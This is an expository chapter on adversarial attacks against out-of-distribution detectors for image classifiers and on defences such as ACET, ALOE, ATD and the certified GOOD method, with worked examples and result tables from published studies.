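An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for pictures of things the classifier never learned to label, whereas the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke looked for signs of tampering. Designers usually test OOD detectors on unaltered pictures, and the best ones do very well. One hard test is telling pictures in CIFAR-100 from pictures in CIFAR-10, which has different classes. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, cites an AUROC of about 98% for a large network on this task and about 96% for people. Changes of a single grey level are enough to make that network do worse than guessing.

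### How detectors score a picture

A high score marks a picture as foreign (OOD), and a low one marks it as familiar (in-distribution). The simplest score is the negative of the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = −max_k p_k(x)

ODIN, a detector from 2017, refines this score. It first changes the picture by a tiny sign step that raises the confidence, because confidence tends to rise more for familiar pictures. It then divides the logits by a large temperature, typically 1,000. Other detectors use the entropy of all the probabilities instead of the largest probability.

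The Mahalanobis score uses the features z that the network computes just before the logits. The designer calculates the average features μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The distance to class k and the score are

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) and s(x) = min_k MD_k(z)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little.

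The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance MD_0 to a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar data, regardless of class:

s(x) = min_k [MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)]

Suppose there are two independent features. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (6, 0). Within each class, the features have variances of 4 and 0.25. If the data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, the overall average is (3, 0) and the overall variances are 13 and 0.25. The table gives the scores of three pictures.

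| Features | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Distance to all data | Mahalanobis score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | 16.69 | 16 | −0.69 |

The picture at (0, 2) has the highest Mahalanobis score because its second feature is very unusual. Its relative score is the same as a typical cat's, because the second feature varies as much within each class as in the whole data set and its contribution cancels out. The relative score therefore does not detect this kind of oddity, but an attacker also cannot lower it by changing the feature. Moving the feature from 2 to 1 would lower the Mahalanobis score from 16 to 4 and leave the relative score unchanged.

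With CLIP, the designer needs no training pictures, only a list of familiar class names and a list of foreign ones. If m(x, w) measures how well picture x matches the name w, the score is

s(x) = max m(x, foreign names) − max m(x, familiar names)

If a photograph matches the out-of-distribution label "airplane" at 27 and its best-matching in-distribution label, "rocket", at 24, its score is the difference, 3. The method works only if someone can guess in advance what the out-of-distribution images will show.

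### Moving the score in either direction

The attacker takes the usual sign steps, with the score's gradient in place of the loss gradient:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t ± α · sign(∇s(x_t)))

The plus sign makes a familiar picture look foreign to the detector, and the minus sign does the reverse. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both dangers with a self-driving car. If an attacker makes a mailbox look familiar, the detector accepts it, and the classifier must give it one of its known labels, perhaps "stop sign". If an attacker makes a real stop sign look foreign, the detector rejects it and the car may not stop.

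To attack detectors based on confidence, Chen and colleagues use smooth substitutes for the confidence score. For in-distribution images, they minimise the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output, which pushes the class probabilities towards being equal. For out-of-distribution images, they minimise the entropy of the output, which pushes the probability of any one class towards 100%.

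### Attacks that start from foreign pictures

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade OOD detectors without attacking their scores directly. They used PGD to alter out-of-distribution images so that CIFAR-10 classifiers gave each one a randomly chosen label with high confidence. Both detectors they tested accept inputs that the classifier labels confidently, so fooling the classifier also fooled the detectors.

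The two detectors were ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier. The classifier was trained to assign equal probability to every class for artificial pictures that a second network generates near the edge of the training data. The designers had set both detectors' thresholds to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures. In the table, the middle columns show the share of altered out-of-distribution pictures that each detector accepted. The last column shows how often the attack produced the chosen label on a different network, adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255.

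| Starting pictures | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 | Adversarially trained network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | – | – | – | 22.9% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.2% | 54.9% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
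| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 21.9% | 87.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images in every out-of-distribution dataset. Under attack, it still detected nearly all the noise images when it used one network architecture, but it missed almost all of them when it used another.

The calibrated classifier's apparently greater robustness is doubtful. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change, the detector still accepted far fewer than 100% of the pictures. An attacker with no limit could replace any picture with a familiar one, so the search must have failed. They suspect that the network's gradients were uninformative, which would be another case of gradient masking.

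The last column shows a gap in adversarial training, which makes the network stable around familiar pictures but does nothing to control its output elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favours the attacker, though, because noise contains little evidence for any class, such as the evidence for "cat" that an attack on a picture of a cat has to overcome. The success rate from noise fell from 87.9% to 7.1% when the attacker aimed for the class that the network considered least likely.

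Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial content-moderation service, using only the confidence scores it returned. They altered 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that the service had rated "safe", and got every image into each of the four other categories ("suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs"). This took about 3,000 queries on average. Someone with many fake accounts could use such images to overwhelm human moderators with false alarms.

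### A stronger network, attacked through its scores

Fort tested whether large networks had solved the problem. He used a vision transformer, ViT-L/16, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 served as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data. Both contain small photographs in a similar style, so the detector has to tell them apart by what the pictures show.

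For each score, the attack took 30 signed-gradient steps of size 0.0003 to lower the score's value on 128 out-of-distribution images. Fort recorded the score and the largest pixel change after each step, then interpolated to find the score at an L∞ distance of 1/255. The attack did not change the in-distribution images.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
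| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | under 10% |

An AUROC of 27.48% means that, given one altered foreign picture and one ordinary familiar picture, the detector takes the familiar one to be more foreign 72.5% of the time. The result can fall below 50% because the attack does not stop when a foreign picture looks typical. In one example, a picture of an airplane began with a Mahalanobis score of about 2,800 and ended at about 600, while typical familiar pictures score around 1,000. The altered airplane therefore looked more familiar than most of the genuine CIFAR-100 pictures. (The formula that Fort prints has a minus sign, but the scores in the examples are positive distances.)

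Reversing the decisions of a detector that does worse than guessing would not repair it, because the reversed detector would misjudge nearly all unaltered pictures. Rejecting suspiciously low scores would not help much either, since the attacker could stop at a score of 1,000.

The attack also works in the other direction. A similar change raised the score of a familiar picture of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800. Fort gives only individual examples of this, so the table doesn't show how reliable the scores are when someone attacks familiar pictures.

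The relative score did much better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score, as the example with two features suggested. If many features vary as much within classes as between them, an attacker can use them against the ordinary score but not against the relative one. The advantage was smaller when the foreign pictures were house numbers from SVHN, which differ from CIFAR-100 in style as well as content. On these pictures, the attack reduced the AUROC from 99.40% to 34.47% for the ordinary score and from 97.19% to 43.22% for the relative score. The SVHN pictures were no harder to disguise, even though they were easy to recognise as foreign before the attack.

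### Ensembles and resolution

Fort also averaged the scores of two networks, ViT-L/16 and a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, and attacked the average. Both networks used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the figures for ViT-L/16 differ from those above.

| Detector | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 97.72% → 56.14% | 96.92% → 69.82% |
| Hybrid | 96.95% → 54.94% | 97.09% → 68.53% |
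| Both averaged | 97.91% → 68.67% | 97.69% → 78.64% |

For the ensemble with the relative score, Fort reports a loss of 9.05 points, but the two AUROC values differ by 19.05. The ensemble did better than either network alone. Averaging helps because a change that lowers one network's score may have little effect on the other's. If the two gradients were unrelated and equally strong, the averaged score would fall about 0.71 (1/√2) times as much as a single network's score for the same budget. The measured AUROC losses were also about 0.7 times those of the single networks, although AUROC need not fall in proportion to the score.

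The size of the picture mattered much more. The main experiments enlarged CIFAR pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 384 by 384 before the attack, so the attacker could change 442,368 values instead of 3,072. When Fort attacked the small pictures and enlarged them afterwards, the AUROC fell only to 93.11% for the Mahalanobis score and 90.13% for the relative Mahalanobis score. This fits the linear account of adversarial examples.

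An attacker who can submit only small images cannot carry out the attack in the main table. This restriction may seldom apply, since many real systems receive large photographs. The relative score also did slightly worse than the ordinary score in the small-image test, which raises a doubt about its value.

### What 128 pictures can prove

The standard error of an AUROC measured on 128 out-of-distribution images and many more in-distribution ones is at most 4.4 points, so chance cannot explain a fall from 97.98% to 41.33%. The small-image test used only 32 out-of-distribution images. Its standard error could be about 5 points, so the difference between 93.11% and 90.13% may be due to chance.

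The attack was also simple. Fort chose the step size arbitrarily, started every attack from the original picture and did not try different objectives. The attack's success still shows that the detectors are vulnerable. But the AUROCs of 71.84% for the relative score and 78.64% for the ensemble are, apart from sampling error, upper limits on their performance against the best attack. A stronger attack within the same budget could lower them, as happened with many classifier defences when they faced stronger attacks. Fort recommends both methods as a partial fix that takes few resources and expects that safety-critical systems will need stronger defences.

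### Which side the attacker controls

The attacks in Fort's tables leave the familiar pictures unaltered, but an attacker may be able to change those as well. In the earlier example with four normal and four unusual inputs, shifting both groups of scores by 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 94% to 37.5%. Shifting either group alone reduced it to 69%.

In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a real detector. They used CLIP as a classifier, gave it only the familiar class names, and took the entropy of its probabilities as the score. They treated six CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and four as foreign, and split CIFAR-100 into 20 familiar and 80 foreign classes. The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

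| Pictures attacked | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.88% | 79.87% |
| Familiar only | 47.42% | 36.86% |
| Foreign only | 13.77% | 14.38% |
| Both | 2.68% | 2.21% |

With the same detector, data and attack budget, performance ranged from slightly worse than guessing to almost completely reversed. Attacks on out-of-distribution images did more damage than attacks on in-distribution images. This is likely because an attacker who wants low entropy only has to make one class much more probable than the rest, while high entropy requires several classes to be almost equally probable.

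Chen and colleagues write that they were the first to consider attacks on familiar pictures. They define the error of a detector G as

½ · P(some permitted change makes G reject a familiar picture) + ½ · P(some permitted change makes G accept a foreign picture)

A detector that accepts every image has an error of 50%, because it is right about all in-distribution images and wrong about all out-of-distribution ones. The attack perturbed both kinds of image in ten steps with a budget of 1/255. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack, averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets.

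| Familiar data | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB traffic signs | 98.45% → 73.27% | 98.81% → 75.41% | 98.29% → 70.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.61% → 10.34% | 93.92% → 28.45% | 88.53% → 32.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.89% → 2.39% | 83.63% → 21.02% | 70.85% → 17.92% |

For the softmax score on both CIFAR sets, the error after the attack was 50% even at the best threshold, so the detector did no better than accepting every picture. Low resolution did not protect these detectors, although the attack changed the small pictures themselves. ODIN's advantage over the plain softmax score may not be real, because the attack used the ordinary softmax output and ignored ODIN's temperature and sign step. The attack also left out the Mahalanobis detector's preprocessing step.

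The traffic-sign detectors seem to have survived fairly well when measured by AUROC. However, a Mahalanobis detector set to accept 95% of the altered traffic signs would also accept all the altered out-of-distribution pictures, and a detector using the softmax score would accept 97.59% of them.

A detector may face one attacker who alters out-of-distribution images so that it accepts them and, at another time, one who alters in-distribution images so that it rejects them. The first attacker has no reason to alter other people's in-distribution images, but the detector uses the same threshold against both attackers. The definition by Chen and colleagues covers this case because it adds up the worst result for each kind of image. An operator worried only about the first kind of attack can use the worst result for out-of-distribution images alone.

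Results from different protocols are not comparable, so Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, report results for attacks on in-distribution images, out-of-distribution images and both. They object that earlier researchers made their defences look strong by attacking only out-of-distribution images or by keeping the perturbation budget at 1/255. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost all the earlier methods they tested did worse than random guessing.

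### Should the detector accept a picture that fools the classifier?

Researchers disagree about what an OOD detector should do with an image that an attacker has altered only to fool the classifier. An example is a picture of a cat, altered so that the classifier labels it "dog".

Chen and colleagues argue that a detector should accept a familiar picture that has been slightly altered to fool the classifier. The change does not alter what the picture shows, so the picture still belongs to the familiar data. The classifier has made an error, and a detector that rejected the picture would add a second. To support this, they attacked classifiers with a budget of 1/255 and measured how many of the altered pictures were flagged by nine detectors, each set to flag 5% of ordinary familiar pictures. The rates ranged from 4.0% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.06% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100.

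These low rates do not establish whether the detectors should have flagged the pictures, because a detector that should have flagged them and failed would give the same result. Scores based on confidence are especially likely to fail, since PGD tends to make the classifier very confident of the wrong label.

Lorenz and colleagues want OOD detectors to flag adversarial pictures, because a detector is supposed to protect a deployed classifier from errors. They tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it, against four attacks on the classifier: PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and a patch attack. DeepFool approximates the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The patch attack runs PGD on a small random area of the picture, with no limit on how much the pixels there may change. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors for ResNet-50 on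 ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 for PGD and FGSM. The nearest-neighbour score measures how close a picture's features are to those of training pictures.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 22.21% |
| ODIN | 0.91% | 72.56% | 65.46% | 15.89% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% | 48.40% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 89.98% |
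| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% | 50.99% |

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors are inadequate, and that only the two Mahalanobis scores detect some of the attacks. The softmax score does worst against PGD, which keeps perturbing the input after the label has changed and so produces very confident mistakes. It does better against DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is still low. The ordinary Mahalanobis score does better against PGD than against DeepFool, probably because PGD moves the features far from every class while DeepFool barely changes them.

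The 99.95% therefore does not show that the Mahalanobis score is robust, because the attacks in this study did not target the score. Fort's attack on the score itself had reduced its AUROC to 41.33% on another network and data set. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise several published defences for the same reason, since their designers attacked the classifier and reported the result as a test of the detector. The study with the 99.95% result also provides little evidence about transformers, because its figures for the transformer Swin-T are identical to those in another column of the same table.

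The two groups got similar results on CIFAR-10 but drew opposite conclusions. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the softmax detector accepted 89% of the classifier-fooling pictures in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who count this as correct behaviour. It accepted 99.3% of the PGD pictures in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, who used a larger perturbation budget and count this as failure.

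Lorenz and colleagues adopt Chen and colleagues' definition, without denying that an altered cat picture comes from the familiar data, and add the condition that the altered picture must change the classifier's attention map. This map shows which parts of a picture contributed most to the label. They used Grad-CAM to compute each picture's map before and after the attack, and compared the two. The condition does not settle the dispute, because the DeepFool attack changed the labels of many pictures while leaving their maps almost unchanged. A detector that relied on these maps would miss those pictures.

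If the detector has to flag every picture that fools the classifier, it has the same task as a tamper detector, and Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification applies to it. If it should accept these pictures, the classifier has to be robust without the detector's help, and a good OOD score doesn't show whether the label is right. Tramèr's definition avoids this choice because it treats the classifier and the detector as one system. Under that definition, however, a car's system can reject every slightly altered stop sign without penalty, which is the failure Chen and colleagues wanted to rule out.

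## Defences for out-of-distribution detectors

Most defences for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors extend adversarial training to OOD images. An earlier method, outlier exposure, lowers a classifier's confidence on such images by training it on many unrelated photographs and rewarding equal class probabilities for them. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found that outlier exposure raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 84.3% to 92.4%. When they searched within 0.01 of each CIFAR-100 image for the point of highest confidence, the AUROC fell to 11.0%, slightly below the 13.0% of an ordinary network under the same attack.

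The remedy is to run that search during training:

1. Train on familiar pictures and their labels as usual.
2. Take a foreign picture and use PGD to find the point within the budget where the classifier is most confident.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the confidence at that point.

### Training around noise

Hein and colleagues introduced this recipe in 2018 as adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). It minimises

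(1/N) Σ_i J(x_i, y_i) + λ · E_z [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ln max_k p_k(z + δ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on familiar pictures, and the second is the logarithm of the highest confidence near a foreign picture z. Their foreign pictures were noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing random values, then blurring the result. They used λ = 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.3, which would damage a photograph but is acceptable for noise because noise has no content to preserve.

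ACET was compared with CEDA, which trains on the same noise without the adversarial search. The table gives the AUROC of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign pictures | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise after a 200-step attack | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The search made the detector robust around noise without raising the classifier's test error. It barely improved detection of unaltered photographs, and neither method helped with CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues attacked only noise among the out-of-distribution inputs, so their results don't show how well ACET would detect an altered photograph of something unfamiliar.

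Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained ACET on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. Under attack with a budget of 0.01, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.7% to 74.5%, a much smaller drop than with outlier exposure. Results improved when they replaced the logarithm of the confidence in the loss with the cross-entropy between the output and equal probabilities. A likely reason is that the gradient of the old loss shrinks as the network becomes more overconfident. If a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.98, the derivative with respect to that class's logit is 0.02 for the old loss and 0.88 for the new one.

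### Attacking both kinds of picture

ACET leaves familiar pictures unaltered in training, so an attacker can still try to make the detector reject them. Chen and colleagues added a search around familiar pictures in a method called ALOE:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_δ −ln p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · E_z [ max_δ −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(z + δ) ]

The first term of the loss is the standard adversarial training loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes, computed at the worst-case point near an out-of-distribution image. Training used λ = 0.5 and took the out-of-distribution images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

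The table shows the effects of the two searches separately. It gives the AUROC, averaged over six out-of-distribution test sets, before and after an attack of size 1/255 on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. The detection score is confidence.

| Familiar pictures in training | Foreign pictures in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered (outlier exposure) | 98.54% → 25.13% | 87.73% → 2.94% |
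| Attacked | None | 87.23% → 66.73% | 71.77% → 41.34% |
| Attacked | Unaltered | 97.76% → 78.39% | 84.57% → 53.80% |
| Attacked | Attacked (ALOE) | 98.34% → 91.26% | 83.72% → 61.20% |

Each search helped, and ALOE reduced classification accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-100. However, it was still a poor detector despite an AUROC of 91.26%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of perturbed in-distribution images, ALOE also accepted 54% of perturbed out-of-distribution images when trained on CIFAR-10 and 92% when trained on CIFAR-100.

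Chen and colleagues also tried larger perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10. ALOE's AUROC under attack was 83.26% at 2/255, 73.46% at 3/255 and 75.52% at 4/255. A larger budget cannot weaken the strongest possible attack on a fixed network, so the rise from 3/255 to 4/255 must mean either that a separate network was trained for each budget or that the attack failed to find the worst perturbations.

### The retest at 8/255

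Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained earlier defences with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is usual for CIFAR-10 classifiers, and attacked their detection scores with PGD. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over eight foreign test sets. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures. OSAD adds denoising layers and learns to reconstruct clean pictures from attacked ones. ATOM trains against attacks on foreign pictures only. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits according to how extreme they are.

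| Defence and score | No attack | Familiar attacked | Foreign attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD (their own) | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

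Every earlier method in the table did worse than chance when the attacker altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, but several stayed above 50% when the attacker altered only one kind. Azizmalayeri and colleagues concede in an appendix that altering one kind is the more reasonable test in practice, since altering both effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Their main claim, that earlier detectors do worse than chance, therefore depends on the harsher test. The best earlier defence was HAT, which its designers built for classification and trained without out-of-distribution images.

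The older defences looked more robust when tested with a small budget because the attacker's effect on a score grows with the budget, roughly in proportion while the score is close to linear. Suppose the scores of a familiar and a foreign picture are 1 apart, and a change of 1/255 to a picture can shift its score by 0.1. An attacker who alters both pictures can reduce the gap to 0.8, and the detector still ranks them correctly. At 8/255 each score can shift by 0.8, which reverses the order. The fall in ALOE's AUROC from 91.26% to 28.7% overstates this effect, because the two studies used different foreign test sets and ALOE's AUROC was already lower in the retest before any attack.

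OSAD is one of the defences whose designers tested them only against attacks on the classifier. In the retest, OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3% under that attack and 54.4% under an attack on the detection score.

### A discriminator trained against attacks

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), uses a separate network D to estimate the probability that a picture is familiar. D receives features f(x) from a classifier trained with HAT. A generator G, trained at the same time, turns random numbers u into invented features that D should mistake for familiar ones. D is trained to maximise

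E_x [ min_δ ln D(f(x + δ)) ] + α · E_z [ min_δ ln(1 − D(f(z + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · E_u [ ln(1 − D(G(u))) ]

with α = 0.5. The foreign pictures z were photographs of food. PGD perturbs the familiar and foreign pictures but not the invented features, which the generator already shapes to deceive D. Attacking those as well made the detector less robust.

Most of ATD's robustness comes from the features it gets from the HAT network. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 69.3% for the full method when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. This fell to 2.9% when they replaced the HAT network with a normally trained one, but only to 51.1% when they kept the HAT features and trained the discriminator without attacks.

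ATD was tested more thoroughly than its predecessors, with 100 PGD steps instead of ten. AutoAttack lowered its AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Examples transferred from other detectors did much less damage than attacks with full access, as expected if the gradients were sound. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, the AUROC was 88.3% at a perturbation size of 4/255. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it was 74.2% at 4/255 and 55.3% at 8/255, barely better than guessing.

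### A cap on confidence

All these figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Bitterwolf and colleagues developed GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) to provide a certificate instead. It computes an upper bound on the network's confidence for all images within the perturbation budget of an out-of-distribution image, and trains the network to make that bound low.

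It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, one multiplies positive weights by upper bounds and negative weights by lower bounds. For the lower bound, one does the reverse:

upper(z) = max(W, 0) · upper(x) + min(W, 0) · lower(x) + b

lower(z) = max(W, 0) · lower(x) + min(W, 0) · upper(x) + b

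A ReLU then sets any negative bound to zero. Suppose a picture has two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. A layer computes the cat logit as 2x₁ − x₂ and the dog logit as x₁ + x₂.

| | Lower bound | Actual value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat logit, 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Dog logit, x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cat minus dog | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

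The cat logit can exceed the dog logit by at most 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, which limits the confidence in "cat" to 64.6%. The dog logit can exceed the cat logit by at most 0.4, which limits the confidence in "dog" to 59.9%. So no change within the budget can raise the confidence above 64.6%, compared with 52.5% on the original picture.

The cap is safe but loose. It combines a cat logit computed with x₁ = 0.6 and a dog logit computed with x₁ = 0.4, and no picture has both values at once. The true difference is x₁ − 2x₂, which cannot exceed 0.4, so the highest possible confidence is 59.9%. Each further layer can add slack of this kind. For K classes, the general cap is

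max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

where u_kl is the upper bound on the logit of class k minus the logit of class l.

GOOD adds the term ln(u²/2 + 1) to the training loss, where u is the largest of these bounds. Early in training, u can be thousands of times larger than the ordinary loss, and the logarithm keeps the term from dominating. GOOD also increases the budget and the term's weight gradually, because otherwise the network may assign every class the same probability on every picture.

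Even after filtering, 80 Million Tiny Images contains pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. Forcing low confidence around one of its dog pictures also lowers confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the cap only to a share of the out-of-distribution pictures in each batch, those with the lowest bounds. For the rest, they trained for low confidence on the picture itself but not on its neighbourhood. GOOD-80 applies the cap to 80% of the out-of-distribution pictures, and GOOD-100 applies it to all of them.

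### What the guarantee costs

The guaranteed AUROC compares confidence on unmodified in-distribution images with an upper bound on confidence for out-of-distribution images under attack. No attack on the out-of-distribution images within the perturbation budget can push the AUROC below this value, but the guarantee does not cover attacks on in-distribution images. The table gives results at budgets of 0.03 for SVHN, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

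| Familiar and foreign data | Network | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.5% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| | ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| | GOOD-100 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
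| | GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| | GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | Ordinary | 99.4% | 88.0% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| | ACET | 99.4% | 95.9% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| | GOOD-100 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

Interval bounds are too loose for networks that were not trained to keep them tight, so a guarantee of 0.0% does not mean that an attacker can reduce the detector's performance to 0.0%.

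The guarantee is close to perfect for telling house numbers from photographs, but weak for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR pair, GOOD-80 has a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. This is provably better than outlier exposure, whose AUROC an actual attack reduced to 11.0%, but still worse than guessing. GOOD-100 raises the guarantee to 54.2% but loses much of its ability to recognise unaltered out-of-distribution images.

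GOOD hardly reduces classification accuracy, whereas a classifier trained with interval bounds to guarantee its labels on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had an accuracy of 71.2%. The difference makes sense because GOOD constrains the network only around out-of-distribution images, where the network has no classes to tell apart. GOOD does lower the clean AUROC, which was 92.4% for outlier exposure, 85.6% for GOOD-80 and 70.0% for GOOD-100.

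### Flat regions that stop an attack

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that attacks fail more easily on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones, for a reason unrelated to robustness. An accurate network has to respond to changes around an in-distribution image, so its output is unlikely to be constant throughout the perturbation budget. Around an out-of-distribution image, however, every unit in some layer may be inactive. The output is then constant and PGD has no gradient to follow, even if the network is very confident at a point slightly further away.

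On MNIST, the usual random start made matters worse. A random change of up to 0.3 per pixel often moved the picture straight into a flat region. Bitterwolf and colleagues adapted the attack in three ways:

- They started some runs within 0.01 of the original picture.
- They started others from a version with the contrast raised as far as the budget allowed, since such pictures more often had a usable gradient.
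- They started further runs from the most damaging pictures found for the other networks.

The evaluation kept the worst result for each image. Without starting points taken from other networks, the attacks made several defences, especially CEDA, look much more robust than they were.

The researchers warn that their attacked AUROCs may be too high, and the last row of the table shows by how much. For GOOD-100 on handwritten letters, the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it lies between 54.2% and 54.7%, so a better attack could lower the AUROC by at most 0.5 percentage points. ACET's 74.5% has no guaranteed lower bound.

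### Stable points for familiar and foreign features

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, try to make the detector undo the attacker's change. Their method, AROS, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features from an adversarially trained classifier. It then draws unlikely points from these distributions to stand in for out-of-distribution features, so it needs no out-of-distribution images.

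The features next pass through a neural ODE, a layer that changes its input z over time according to dz/dt = h(z). A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, which is stable if points that start near it stay near it. AROS trains the layer so that in-distribution and out-of-distribution features settle at different stable points, and a final layer with perpendicular weight vectors keeps the two groups apart.

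The rule dz/dt = z − z³ is a one-dimensional example with stable points at −1 and 1. A feature pushed slightly away from 1 returns, and its displacement shrinks exponentially at a rate of about 2 per unit of time. In more dimensions, an equilibrium is stable if each diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives of h is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The training loss is lower when the matrix has this pattern.

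Stability is a weaker guarantee than GOOD's cap because it holds only for sufficiently small displacements, and the theorem does not specify how small in pixels. In the example, a feature at −0.05 moves to −1 and one at 0.05 moves to 1. The layer corrects small changes near a stable point but magnifies them near the boundary between the two stable points, where an attacker would aim.

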